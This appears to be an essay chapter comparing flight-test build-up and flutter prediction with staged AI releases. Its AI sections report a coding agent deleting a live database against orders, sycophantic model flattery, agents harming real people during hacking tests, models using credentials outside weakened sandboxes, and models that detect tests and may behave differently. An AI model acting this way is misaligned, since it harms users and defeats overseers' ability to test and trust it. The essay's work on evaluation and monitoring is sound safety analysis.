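Anyone on the team who doubts that the safety margins are still adequate has a duty to call a halt, and the Flight Test Safety Committee wants people to be free to do so without fear of punishment. It also wants the team to agree beforehand on the exact words for calling one. "Abort" might stop the current test point, while "terminate" might set off equipment that ends the whole flight, which on an uncrewed vehicle can mean destroying it.

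### Choosing the order and the size of the steps

After every flight, engineers revise their estimates of the remaining margin and of how quickly it shrinks as speed increases. They can take larger steps where measurements have closely matched predictions, but need smaller ones near a predicted limit or where theory is weak. The crew should also accelerate slowly enough to respond before the margin is gone. For example, a crew that needs five seconds to notice trouble and slow down should not use up the margin in three.

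Test plans often go from low speed to high and from small control movements to large ones. In *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*, Jespersen (2021), a US Navy test pilot then teaching at a test pilot school, gives cases in which this is the more dangerous order. For example, the T-6B, a propeller-driven trainer, rolls slowly at low and medium speeds. If the pilot begins a full roll with a small stick movement, the nose drops a long way while the aircraft is upside down, and the roll ends in a steep dive. A larger movement finishes the roll sooner and more predictably.

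Jespersen's other example is the T-38C, a jet trainer that is sluggish at low speed and very sensitive at high speed. A pilot who starts at low speed may get used to pulling hard, then pull just as hard at high speed and overstress the aircraft, so starting at high speed may be safer. Jespersen still recommends building up from the envelope, but he wants teams to reconsider the sequence as they learn. Even with well-known aircraft, teams partly discover the safe order by testing.

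### The X-59's first year

NASA and Lockheed Martin built the X-59 to show that a long, thin aircraft can fly faster than sound with a quiet thump instead of a sonic boom. FlightGlobal describes it as a single-pilot, single-engine jet. Its first flight, on 28 October 2025, lasted 67 minutes and reached 12,000 feet and 230 mph, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026).

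After a period of maintenance, the aircraft flew again in March 2026. Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026) reports that by 28 April the aircraft had made nine flights, spent ten hours in the air and reached about Mach 0.95, or 95 per cent of the speed of sound. After reviewing its progress in late May, the team announced that the aircraft would make its first supersonic flight at about 43,000 feet and then fly at Mach 1.4 at about 55,000 feet, the conditions it was designed for (NASA, 2026).

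On 5 June, the X-59 reached Mach 1.1 and 43,400 feet with an F-15 flying chase, and the pilot spent the flight checking how the aircraft handled below and above the speed of sound (NASA, 2026). A week later, it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet. NASA (2026) called this a major milestone, and months of performance testing still remained.

A jump from Mach 1.1 to 1.4 in one week looks large, but speed is only part of what loads an aircraft. The pressure of the oncoming air is proportional to the static air pressure multiplied by the square of the Mach number. In a standard atmosphere, the static pressure at 55,000 feet is about 57 per cent of its value at 43,400 feet. The square of 1.4/1.1 is 1.62, and 0.57 × 1.62 is about 0.93. So on 12 June the air pressed on the aircraft slightly less than it had a week before, if each flight reached its top speed near its greatest altitude. The same calculation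 for other dates gives:

| Date in 2026 | Top speed | Greatest altitude | Pressure of the oncoming air (5 June = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Mach 0.95 | 43,000 feet | 76 |
| 5 June | Mach 1.1 | 43,400 feet | 100 |
| 12 June | Mach 1.4 | 55,000 feet | 93 |
| 21 August | Mach 1.2 | 49,000 feet | 91 |

The step to Mach 1.4 was still risky because shock waves can upset the controls. But the team changed speed and altitude together, which kept one of the main dangers nearly constant while they explored another.

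The table also helps to explain the 25th flight, on 21 August, which reached only Mach 1.2 but put almost the same pressure on the airframe as the faster flight of 12 June. The team had reached its target speed early, and NASA (2026) says much of the remaining work was checking the rest of the envelope, including its "low and slow" end. At the same Mach number, the oncoming air presses about four times as hard at 12,000 feet as at 43,000. Slow flight brings an aircraft closer to the stall, and every aircraft has to fly slowly to land.

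During these flights engineers used what NASA calls a "real-time digital twin", a computer model that compares flight data with simulated predictions as the data arrive. According to NASA, the predictions closely matched how well the pilot could control the aircraft, how near it came to instability, and the forces bending and twisting it. The team still made small changes to the control software and removed a fault that had turned nuisance alerts into warnings.

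This shows the build-up loop working. However, an outsider can't tell from NASA's public accounts how large a difference would have counted as a mismatch, or whether the team repeated any test points because of one.

By late October the X-59 had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 and more than 56,000 feet (Ryan, 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*), short of the planned maximum of Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet. NASA took ownership of the aircraft from Lockheed Martin on 18 November, after an acceptance review. *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the review as a step towards closing the contract. NASA is still expanding the envelope while it prepares to measure the aircraft's noise. In the spring it had aimed to finish both jobs by the end of 2026, according to ASDNews, but with five weeks of the year left it had finished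 neither.

The X-59 is an experimental research aircraft that has no type certificate and is not intended to carry passengers. NASA runs its own approval process. A board of its experts examines the hazards, then a board of senior people from NASA and Lockheed Martin makes a recommendation to the director of the Armstrong centre, who signs the airworthiness certificate. NASA plans to fly the aircraft over several American communities and ask residents about the noise, so that regulators can write rules for future supersonic airliners.

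### A step too far: the Bell X-2

The US Air Force flew the Bell X-2, a rocket aircraft, in the 1950s to study flight at several times the speed of sound. A bomber carried it up and released it, the rocket burned for a couple of minutes, and the pilot glided back to a dry lakebed. In July 1956 Frank Everest flew it to Mach 2.87. The Air Force was about to hand the aircraft to NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, and wanted to pass Mach 3 first.

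On 27 September Captain Milburn Apt made the attempt. He was an experienced test pilot but had never flown a rocket aircraft. His instructions were to follow the most efficient path to high speed and to avoid rapid control movements above Mach 2.7, because engineers knew that the X-2 lost stability as it went faster. Apt flew the climb almost perfectly and reached about Mach 3.2, becoming the first person to exceed Mach 3. He then began to turn for home while still above Mach 3, and the aircraft tumbled out of control. He separated the nose capsule, as the escape system required, but could not get out of it in time and died when it hit the desert.

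The cause was inertial coupling. In an aircraft with a long, heavy body and short wings, a roll can swing the nose up or sideways, and at high speed the tail may be too weak to bring it back. Chuck Yeager had nearly died the same way in the X-1A, another rocket aircraft, in 1953. According to histories of the accident, Apt may have turned early because his instruments lagged and showed a lower speed, or because he feared he was getting too far from the lakebed.

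Apt's flight exceeded Everest's speed by 0.33 in Mach number, and the X-59's step from Mach 1.1 to 1.4 was almost as large. The steps differed in what the pilot could do at the end. A jet pilot can hold a speed, make a small control movement, wait for the control room to assess the response and slow down if it is wrong. Apt's rocket would soon run out of fuel, and he had to turn the aircraft round to get home. He also had no practice at the speeds just below. When the dangerous part began, he could no longer stop after a step, which is the last part of premise 2.

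### One lever at the wrong moment: SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built to take paying passengers to the edge of space. Its twin tail booms could swing upwards into a position called the feather, which kept the vehicle stable as it fell back into the atmosphere. Locks held the booms down during the climb. On 31 October 2014, during its fourth rocket-powered flight, the vehicle broke up near Koehn Dry Lake in California. The co-pilot died and the pilot was badly hurt.

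The NTSB's official investigation, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), found from cockpit video and flight data that the co-pilot unlocked the feather just after Mach 0.8. Procedure required him to unlock it at Mach 1.4, so that the crew would know the locks worked before they needed the feather for re-entry. Near the speed of sound, the air pushed on the tail harder than the actuators could resist, and the feather opened by itself (NTSB).

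Smaller steps in speed would not have helped. SpaceShipTwo had flown through this speed range on earlier powered flights with the feather locked, but those flights could not show what would happen if someone moved the lever early. The lever had only two positions, so the team could not work up to the mistake gradually.

The hazard review should have caught the risk of unlocking the feather too early. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015) quotes an NTSB investigator as saying that Scaled had not considered that a pilot might unlock it before Mach 1.4, and so had built no safeguard against it. Air & Space's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error* reports that the developers had concentrated on the opposite danger, unlocking too late. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the surviving pilot told investigators the rule against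 early unlocking was "common knowledge", but could not remember whether he had learned it in a design review or in conversation.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to protect the vehicle against a single human error. SpaceNews reports that the board thought the co-pilot had acted early because of time pressure and because of vibration and loads he had not recently felt. The board also criticised the FAA's commercial space office for rushing approval of the experimental permit. The office had waived a requirement that Scaled analyse hazards from human error. The NTSB mentioned pressure inside the FAA to process applications quickly, but did not specify where it came from.

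AI agents, too, can take single actions that do all their damage at once. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent had been working on the project for days, and its earlier work gave no measure of how close it was to deleting the database. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. Virgin Galactic, which took over SpaceShipTwo's test programme, similarly added a device that physically stops the crew from unlocking the feather too early. A developer needs a barrier like these in place before testing an agent that can take such an action, because testers have nothing to measure as they build up to it.

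### GPT-2, released by size

The best-known attempt to release an AI model in steps began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text. The company at first withheld the full version, predicting that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It published a version with 124 million weights immediately, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

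During the staged release of GPT-2, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's articles were. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) gives average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last step doubled the model's size but raised the score by only 0.19, and OpenAI cited this small rise as a reason to release the full model. It had also trained a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95 per cent of the time, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

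This is closer to the aviation method than most of what followed. The steps were in a sensible order, and a measured trend informed the last decision. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it faced no commercial deadline. But it had not decided in advance what credibility score or number of incidents would stop the release.

OpenAI could pause between releases but couldn't reverse one, because people had already downloaded the smaller models and no one can recall a file from thousands of private computers. OpenAI also didn't fully control the pace. In August, two computer science graduates from Brown University published a reproduction of the full model, and after that OpenAI could delay little by withholding its own. A manufacturer that pauses a flight test doesn't have to worry that a rival will fly the same prototype.

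### Iterative deployment

OpenAI later adopted a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases successive systems to the public, learns from how people use them and improves its safeguards. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it explained that it had been cautious about GPT-2 because it expected a single sudden leap to human-level AI. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thought society would adapt better by living with each in turn.

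The main argument for the policy is that use reveals what tests miss. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which OpenAI published in 2022, reports that the company had worried most about political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Testing against the original list of fears would not have revealed how common these were. Flight testers hold a similar view. NASA (2026) quotes Wayne Ringelberg, chief pilot at the Armstrong centre, on technologies that have passed their laboratory and wind-tunnel tests: "you never really know how they'll perform until you fly them."

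Critics can accept all of this and still object that a public launch is too large a step. Ringelberg's test flights involve one aircraft, a trained crew and a control room. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022. Unless the developer limits registrations, demand determines how many people a public launch exposes. A public launch also yields poor measurements, because users don't report most failures and the developer often can't tell from a conversation whether the chatbot's advice did harm.

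An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, shows how the loop can fail at the comparison stage. OpenAI had tested the update with its usual automated evaluations and a trial on a small share of users, and both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with nearly everything, including harmful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

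OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a launch process that had no test for flattery and let favourable numbers outweigh the testers' unease. Under the Flight Test Safety Committee's guidance, any one of those testers could have called an abort. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely.

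Both sides can cite this case. Public use exposed the fault within days, and OpenAI could restore the old version because it ran the model on its own machines. Developers can't recall published weights this way, and most aircraft accidents can't be undone. But people whose job was to warn of such problems had done so before the release, and a smaller release with a firm stopping rule might have produced the same information.

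Critics also doubt that companies will wait for results when a launch date is near. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to meet a May launch, and had invited staff to a celebration before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Fast testing isn't necessarily bad, but the order of events is worrying because a control gate has no purpose if the launch date is already fixed.

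Flight testing has the same pressures. The Flight Test Safety Committee lists schedules, marketing requests and production among the pressures on test teams, and the Air Force's wish to pass Mach 3 before giving up the X-2 had little to do with what the previous flight had shown. On the day the X-59 first flew supersonic, NASA's administrator announced that it would fly at Mach 1.4 a week later. People who can refuse to meet a date protect the tests from these pressures. The committee recommends an independent safety officer who reports to senior management and can stop the tests.

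### Limited access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic took a more cautious step with Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to about a dozen large technology and finance organisations and more than 40 other groups that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and said the skill had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The change from one model to the next was abrupt. In an experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

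This is a problem for premise 2. Anthropic could choose how many organisations to admit, and it began with few. It could not control the model's ability as finely, which jumped from one version to the next. GPT-2's scores had levelled off as the model grew, and anyone who expected hacking skill to level off too would have been badly wrong.

Anthropic stopped before general release and lost some sales by doing so, which suggests that it wasn't deciding by a commercial deadline. For the first time, it also held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use an early version widely. But its published safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision depended on its leaders' judgement at the time. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before offering models of this kind more widely, but it gave no figure that they had to reach.

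In February 2026, OpenAI started a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for work that it restricts for other customers. Programmes like these let developers use the number and type of users as an axis for expanding deployment. They are less informative about what will happen once access widens, because vetted defenders are unlikely to try what a criminal would.

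### What a test card for an agent would need

A developer could make its steps more explicit than they were in any of these releases. Suppose a coding agent works for an hour at a time without approval, programmers have to undo its changes in 4 per cent of runs, and the developer wants to allow two hours. If mistakes are equally likely in each hour, programmers should have to undo changes in about 8 per cent of the longer runs. The developer could try 100 of these runs on private copies of the software and decide in advance to stop if more than 12 have to be undone, or if the agent even once tries to use a password outside its task.

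With 100 independent runs and a true rate of 8 per cent, the test would stop a satisfactory agent about one time in 18. If the true rate were 16 per cent, twice the prediction, the agent would still pass about one time in six. The developer could make both errors less likely by adding runs. Software can often repeat the same test nearly a thousand times in a morning, which a test pilot can't do.

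The rule about passwords is weaker. If the agent misused a password in one of every 1,000 runs, 100 runs would show no misuse about nine times out of ten, and a single misuse might do serious damage. The developer would have to keep the passwords out of the agent's reach, as Replit did with its live databases, and use the count of failed runs only for mistakes the developer can tolerate.

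## Warning signs before a limit is reached

A stopping rule protects a crew only if some reading changes before anything breaks. Premise 3 is that this warning comes before harm. Flutter is a severe test of the premise because a harmless vibration can become destructive within seconds. Engineers have been looking for an early sign of flutter since the 1930s.

### Clearing an aircraft of flutter

The work begins with a ground vibration test. Engineers support the complete aircraft on soft mounts so that its bouncing does not mix with the vibration of its structure. They attach shakers and measure the motion at many points. An aircraft vibrates in a set of patterns called modes, each with its own frequency and damping. For example, the wing bends up and down in one mode and twists in another.

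Engineers use the results to check a mathematical model of the structure. They then add the air forces on a vibrating wing and calculate the frequency and damping of each mode at increasing speeds. The lowest speed at which any mode's damping reaches zero is the predicted flutter speed. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), the agency's current guidance, calls for manufacturers to cover the full range of fuel loads, ice on the wings, and failures such as a broken engine mount.

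The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aeroelastic stability requirements* mandate that an airliner be free of flutter at every speed up to 15 per cent above its design dive speed, measured in equivalent airspeed. That margin amounts to about 32 per cent more aerodynamic pressure. Crews test a new design only up to its flight-test dive speed, which is no higher than the design dive speed. For higher speeds, the manufacturer shows mainly by calculation that the aircraft is free of flutter.

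The flights must therefore show that the calculation is believable. The rule requires "a proper margin of damping" throughout and allows no large and rapid loss of damping as the aircraft nears its top test speed. The FAA sets no minimum figure for damping in flight, but it asks testers to look for a clear trend of damping against speed and to fly more test points if they can't find one.

At each test point, something has to make the structure vibrate. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes the methods engineers have tried. A pilot can jab the controls, which costs nothing but excites only the slower modes, up to about 10 cycles per second. The flight control system can oscillate the control surfaces. Test teams have also used spinning weights, small rockets and ordinary turbulence.

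A flight test can miss flutter if it excites the aircraft too weakly. In one test in the 1950s, a crew pulsed the rudder at one speed without causing flutter, but small rockets then set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. The aircraft had already flown faster than its flutter speed without anyone knowing. In 1986 a small aircraft, the Transavia PL12, passed flutter tests that used control pulses and turbulence, but its rudder and tail boom later shook violently in rough weather.

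Next, engineers measure how fast the vibration dies away. The simplest way is to compare two peaks that are n cycles apart, with heights x₀ and xₙ. For light damping, the damping ratio is:

ζ = ln(x₀ / xₙ) / (2πn)

At a damping ratio of 6 per cent, each swing is about 31 per cent smaller than the one before. At 2 per cent it is about 12 per cent smaller. At zero the vibration never dies away, and below zero it grows. Modern teams fit a computer model to the aircraft's response over a range of frequencies, which gives the frequency and damping of several modes at once. While the aircraft is still in the air, they plot these values against speed and extend the trend to the next test point.

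### A worked example

Suppose a crew takes these readings. The last column draws a straight line through the two latest readings and extends it to zero.

| Speed (knots) | Damping | Estimated flutter speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | |
| 320 | 5% | 420 |
| 340 | 4% | 420 |
| 360 | 2% | 380 |

Up to 340 knots, damping falls by one percentage point every 20 knots, leaving 4 per cent. At that rate, it should reach zero at 420 knots. At 360 knots the team expects 3 per cent but measures 2. Damping is now falling twice as fast, so the estimated limit drops to 380 knots, which leaves a margin of 20 knots instead of the expected 60.

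If the dive speed is 360 knots, the design must be free of flutter up to 414 knots. Based on the first three readings, it would pass by 6 knots, but with the fourth it would fall well short.

The estimate also depends on how the line is extended. The best-fit straight line through all four readings reaches zero damping at 395 knots, because the older readings pull it upwards, while a curve through the last three reaches zero at 374 knots. Measurement error adds to the spread. If the true damping at 360 knots were half a point higher than the reading, the two-point estimate would be 393 knots, and if it were half a point lower, the estimate would be 372.

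### When damping falls too late

The example is a favorable case because damping falls steadily from the start. Damping could instead stay near 5 per cent at all four speeds and then collapse at 375, in which case a line through the four readings would not reach zero. Kehoe warns that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and that engineers can't accurately extend damping trends to higher speeds.

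Flutter usually starts only when a wing twists and bends at the same frequency. The two frequencies differ in still air, and the airflow brings them closer together as speed rises, but damping may change little until they nearly match.

In 1964 Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a flutter margin that uses both frequency and damping. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, gives the formula for two modes, where ω₁ and ω₂ are their frequencies and β₁ and β₂ the rates at which their vibrations die away:

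F = A² + 4β₁β₂B − C²

A = (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2

B = (ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + (β₁ + β₂)²/2

C = [(β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁)] × (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₁ + β₂)²/2

F is positive while the wing is stable. If β₁ is zero, A and C are equal and the middle term vanishes, so F is zero too, and the same happens if β₂ is zero. When damping is light and the frequencies are well apart, the formula reduces to roughly:

F ≈ (ω₂² − ω₁²)² × β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂)²

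F can reveal a change that a plot of damping alone would not show. Suppose the modes start at 14 and 22 cycles per second, and the airflow brings them to 16 and 20 while both decay rates stay the same. The difference between the squares of the frequencies falls from 288 to 144, so F falls to about a quarter of its starting value.

In theory, F is a quadratic function of aerodynamic pressure. Engineers can fit a curve to readings at three or more pressures and predict the pressure at which F reaches zero. The prediction depends on good measurements of both modes and on the flutter arising from those two modes.

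Model-based methods start from the theoretical model instead. One of them, the flutterometer, compares the model with the aircraft's measured response at each test point, then expands the model into a range of possible aircraft broad enough to include that response. Its estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it uses the lowest speed at which any aircraft in the range would flutter. *Improved Flight Test Procedures for Flutter Clearance* reports that worst-case calculations of this kind for an F/A-18 research aircraft showed flutter might begin closer to the flight envelope than previously estimated.

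### Flying a small wing to destruction

Engineers rarely learn how accurate these predictions are, because they stop testing before the aircraft flutters. NASA solved this by building an expendable wing, the Aerostructures Test Wing, which was 18 inches long and weighed 2.66 pounds. It had a foam core, a fibreglass skin and a thin carbon-fibre boom, with no metal in its main structure. Patches of a material that flexes under voltage shook the wing, while eighteen strain gauges and three accelerometers recorded its motion. On the ground it bent at about 14 cycles per second and twisted at about 22.

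NASA mounted the wing under an F-15 fighter and flew it four times in April 2001, according to Tech Briefs. At each of 21 test points, the instruments recorded 30 seconds of turbulence, and then the patches swept through a range of frequencies for a minute. On the last flight, the wing fluttered and broke at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots.

Lind then applied five prediction methods to the flight data: damping extrapolation, the flutter margin, the flutterometer, one that tracks how the shape of the vibration's decay changes, and one that fits a statistical model to the response to turbulence. The table gives each method's error in feet per second when it used data from only one Mach number. A positive error is the dangerous kind because it means the method predicted flutter at a higher speed than the true one.

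| Mach number | True flutter speed | Damping | Flutter margin | Decay shape | Turbulence model | Flutterometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 660 | +4 | none | +72 | −69 | −8 |
| 0.60 | 705 | −48 | none | −9 | +10 | −8 |
| 0.65 | 749 | none | none | none | +2,118 | −8 |
| 0.70 | 791 | −11 | none | none | −40 | −9 |
| 0.75 | 832 | none | +11 | +5 | −26 | −11 |
| 0.80 | 871 | +11 | −1 | +13 | +15 | −19 |

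"None" means the calculation produced a negative or imaginary speed. At Mach 0.80 every method came within about 2 per cent of the true speed, and the flutter margin method was almost exact. Among the methods that use no theoretical model of the wing, only the turbulence model gave an answer at Mach 0.65, and it was nearly four times the true speed.

The comparison that makes the flutterometer look much steadier is biased in its favour. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so Lind had to estimate the other "true" flutter speeds from a model and assumptions about the wing. The flutterometer is also model-based, so it was likely to agree with those estimates.

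Lind also used the test points from all Mach numbers, as a test team might during a real programme. Below about 350 knots, the four methods without a theoretical model gave estimates too scattered to use safely. Above 350 knots they converged on 460, with damping extrapolation and the flutter margin performing best. The flutterometer gave a cautious estimate after the first test point and kept it to the end, so it never converged on the true speed. Lind recommends starting with the flutterometer and relying more on the other methods as the aircraft nears the speed it predicts.

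The damping readings explain the late convergence. They showed no trend towards instability until the wing neared 350 knots, which was 76 per cent of its flutter speed. Also, only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable figure, because the bending mode had barely moved at several of the slower ones. For this small wing, premise 3 held only over the last quarter of the speed range, and the many healthy readings before that contained almost no information about where the limit lay. Other aircraft may behave differently.

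### Two rolls before the Gulfstream crash

A Gulfstream G650 crashed in April 2011, killing its crew, after earlier flights had produced clear warning signs. NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) explains how Gulfstream misread them.

A wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) close to the runway than higher up. Gulfstream had estimated the reduction at 2 degrees, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. Shortly before the accident, a flight test engineer misinterpreted some flight data and lowered the estimate to about 1.6 degrees. Calculations after the crash put the reduction at up to 3.25 degrees for the flap setting the crew was using.

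| Condition on the accident flight | Angle of attack |
|---|---|
| Predicted stall, away from the ground | 14.7° |
| Predicted stall, near the ground | 13.1° |
| Stall warning set to begin | 12.3° |
| Actual stall | about 11.2° |

During an earlier test in November 2010, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after lift-off. The test team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and he repeated the test immediately. At a briefing later that month, he presented data showing that the angle of attack had peaked at 11.5 degrees, below the predicted stall angle, and nobody present considered that the wing might have stalled anyway.

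On 14 March 2011 it happened again, with the same roll of 8 degrees. While still in the cockpit, the pilots first thought, correctly, that the aircraft had stalled. Afterwards an engineer and one of the pilots saw in the data that the angle of attack had again peaked at 11.5 degrees, and the engineers expected no stall below 13. The two concluded that the aircraft had slipped sideways and that an inactive yaw damper, a device that suppresses swings of the nose, had made the roll worse. They had rejected the measurement because it contradicted the prediction it was meant to test.

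Gulfstream had also raised the threshold for the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's controls as a stall approaches. The shaker kept going off during take-off tests and spoiling them, so in early March engineers moved the threshold from 85 to 90 per cent of the wing's usable range. For the accident flight, this cut the supposed margin before a stall from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. Even the old setting, which corresponded to 11.6 degrees, would have been too high.

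On 2 April the right wing stalled just as the aircraft left the ground. The stick shaker started about one and a half seconds later, a fraction of a second before the wingtip hit the runway. The pilot correctly pushed the nose down, but the shaker stopped while the wing was still stalled.

The NTSB found that the data from the two earlier rolls were enough to calculate the true stall angle. It also found that Gulfstream had set take-off speeds the aircraft could not achieve, and that the team kept trying more aggressive techniques to reach them. The company had promised buyers a take-off distance of 6,000 feet and was aiming for certification by the third quarter of 2011. The NTSB noted that with correct speeds, the crew could have flown the tests safely without knowing the exact stall angle.

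Gulfstream had investigated similar rolls thoroughly on two earlier models. In those cases the wingtip had struck the runway or the aircraft had landed hard, and the FAA was taking part in the flights. The company's chief test pilot thought the FAA's presence might explain why those investigations were more thorough. The G650's earlier rolls caused no damage, and no outsider witnessed them, which made it easier for Gulfstream to accept an explanation that let testing continue.

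The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, acted more cautiously in 2026. During one of its hacking tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people, far outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. It resumed most of its work around the beginning of October. Pausing was the right response, but the anomaly had already affected people outside the test, whereas Gulfstream could have stopped when the only consequence was an awkward take-off.

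### A counterpart for damping

Testers can measure damping on a flight where nothing goes wrong, and they know that flutter begins on any aircraft when damping falls to zero. AI developers mostly have failure rates. They have no measure that they can take when nothing goes wrong and that marks the limit at the same value for every system.

One of the better warning signs comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports how often models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox (an environment meant to confine them) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

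Such a rate is useful as a warning, as a record of the Gulfstream's rolls could have been. It measures how often an agent fails under test conditions, and a rise from one version to the next would be a reason to stop. But no one knows what rate marks the limit. Serious harm in real use might be likely at 3 per cent or unlikely at 39, depending on how often the same temptation arises in real tasks and what an agent could reach outside its sandbox.

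Measurements from runs that ended well would be a closer counterpart to damping. A developer could count how often an agent considered a forbidden step before rejecting it, how many corrections it needed, or how near it came to a spending limit. If these numbers worsened steadily as runs grew longer, the developer could extend the trend to the next planned length and compare that forecast with what happens. Nobody has yet shown that these numbers worsen before serious failures occur. Lind's low-speed data show that even a relevant measurement can give no warning for most of the approach to a limit.

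### Gradual gains and sudden ones

Dangerous skills raise a separate problem. A model can't misuse an ability it lacks, so testing a small model may give no warning of what a larger one could do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones did much better. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted these abilities.

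Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. A model that gets three digits of a four-digit sum right scores zero if the test accepts only fully correct answers. When they scored arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size.

Steady progress on single steps can also look like a sudden leap to anyone who counts only completed tasks. Suppose an attack on a computer needs 50 steps in a row, and the model's chance of success is the same and independent at each. At 90 per cent per step, it completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 95 per cent it succeeds about once in 13, and at 99 per cent about six times in ten. Zimmerman and Weissenburger addressed a similar problem with sudden flutter by replacing a measure that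 drops sharply only at a late stage with one that declines earlier.

This is a good reason to measure steps as well as finished attacks, but it does not make the leap harmless, because completed attacks hurt victims however smoothly the underlying skills improved. Averages over steps can also mislead. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox attacks, while Opus 4.6 produced two. That jump could have come from slightly better reliability at every step, or equally from mastering one step that had blocked earlier models. In the second case, the average would barely have changed.

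Steady progress can also outpace the testing schedule. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, describes "an extraordinary pace of development". A developer that measures a skill only when it has a new model to release may see a large jump between results even if the skill improved smoothly. Testing intermediate versions during training would give more data points, as smaller increases in speed do in flight tests.

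### Models that recognise a test

An airframe behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently in a test, because tests often contain clues that they are tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen the same tendency in its newer models.

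A hypothetical example shows how unreliable this can make a measured failure rate. A model suspects it is being tested in 96 of 100 test runs, and it misbehaves in 3 of the 100. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, 3 per cent is a fair estimate for similar situations in real use. If all 3 failures came from the 4 runs without suspicion, the rate in real use could be around 75 per cent. The total of 3 failures is consistent with both explanations. Looking only at runs without suspicion would help, but the tester would need about 2,500 runs to collect 100 of them, and would have to identify them.

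Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models. But Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox, so frequent suspicion probably doesn't fully explain the low rate. This is modest reassurance, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic has said that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is one. If it had the same thought in ordinary use, it would have no reason to behave differently there. The danger is that a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, so testers need to know how often it suspects a test in each.

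Flight tests have also given misleadingly good results, such as when rudder pulses failed to reveal flutter. Testers responded by shaking the structure harder. The equivalent for an AI model is a stronger temptation to misbehave, which may work badly because it often makes the scenario less realistic and easier to recognise as a test. Developers can make the test's tools and data more lifelike, but a more capable model may still notice subtler clues.

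### Instruments inside the model

Developers may be able to find warning signs in a model's internal activity instead of relying on its behavior. This activity consists of numbers that researchers can record during every run, much as strain gauges record the bending of a wing. If some pattern in those numbers reliably accompanied deception, a monitor could detect the deception even when the model's answer looked innocent.

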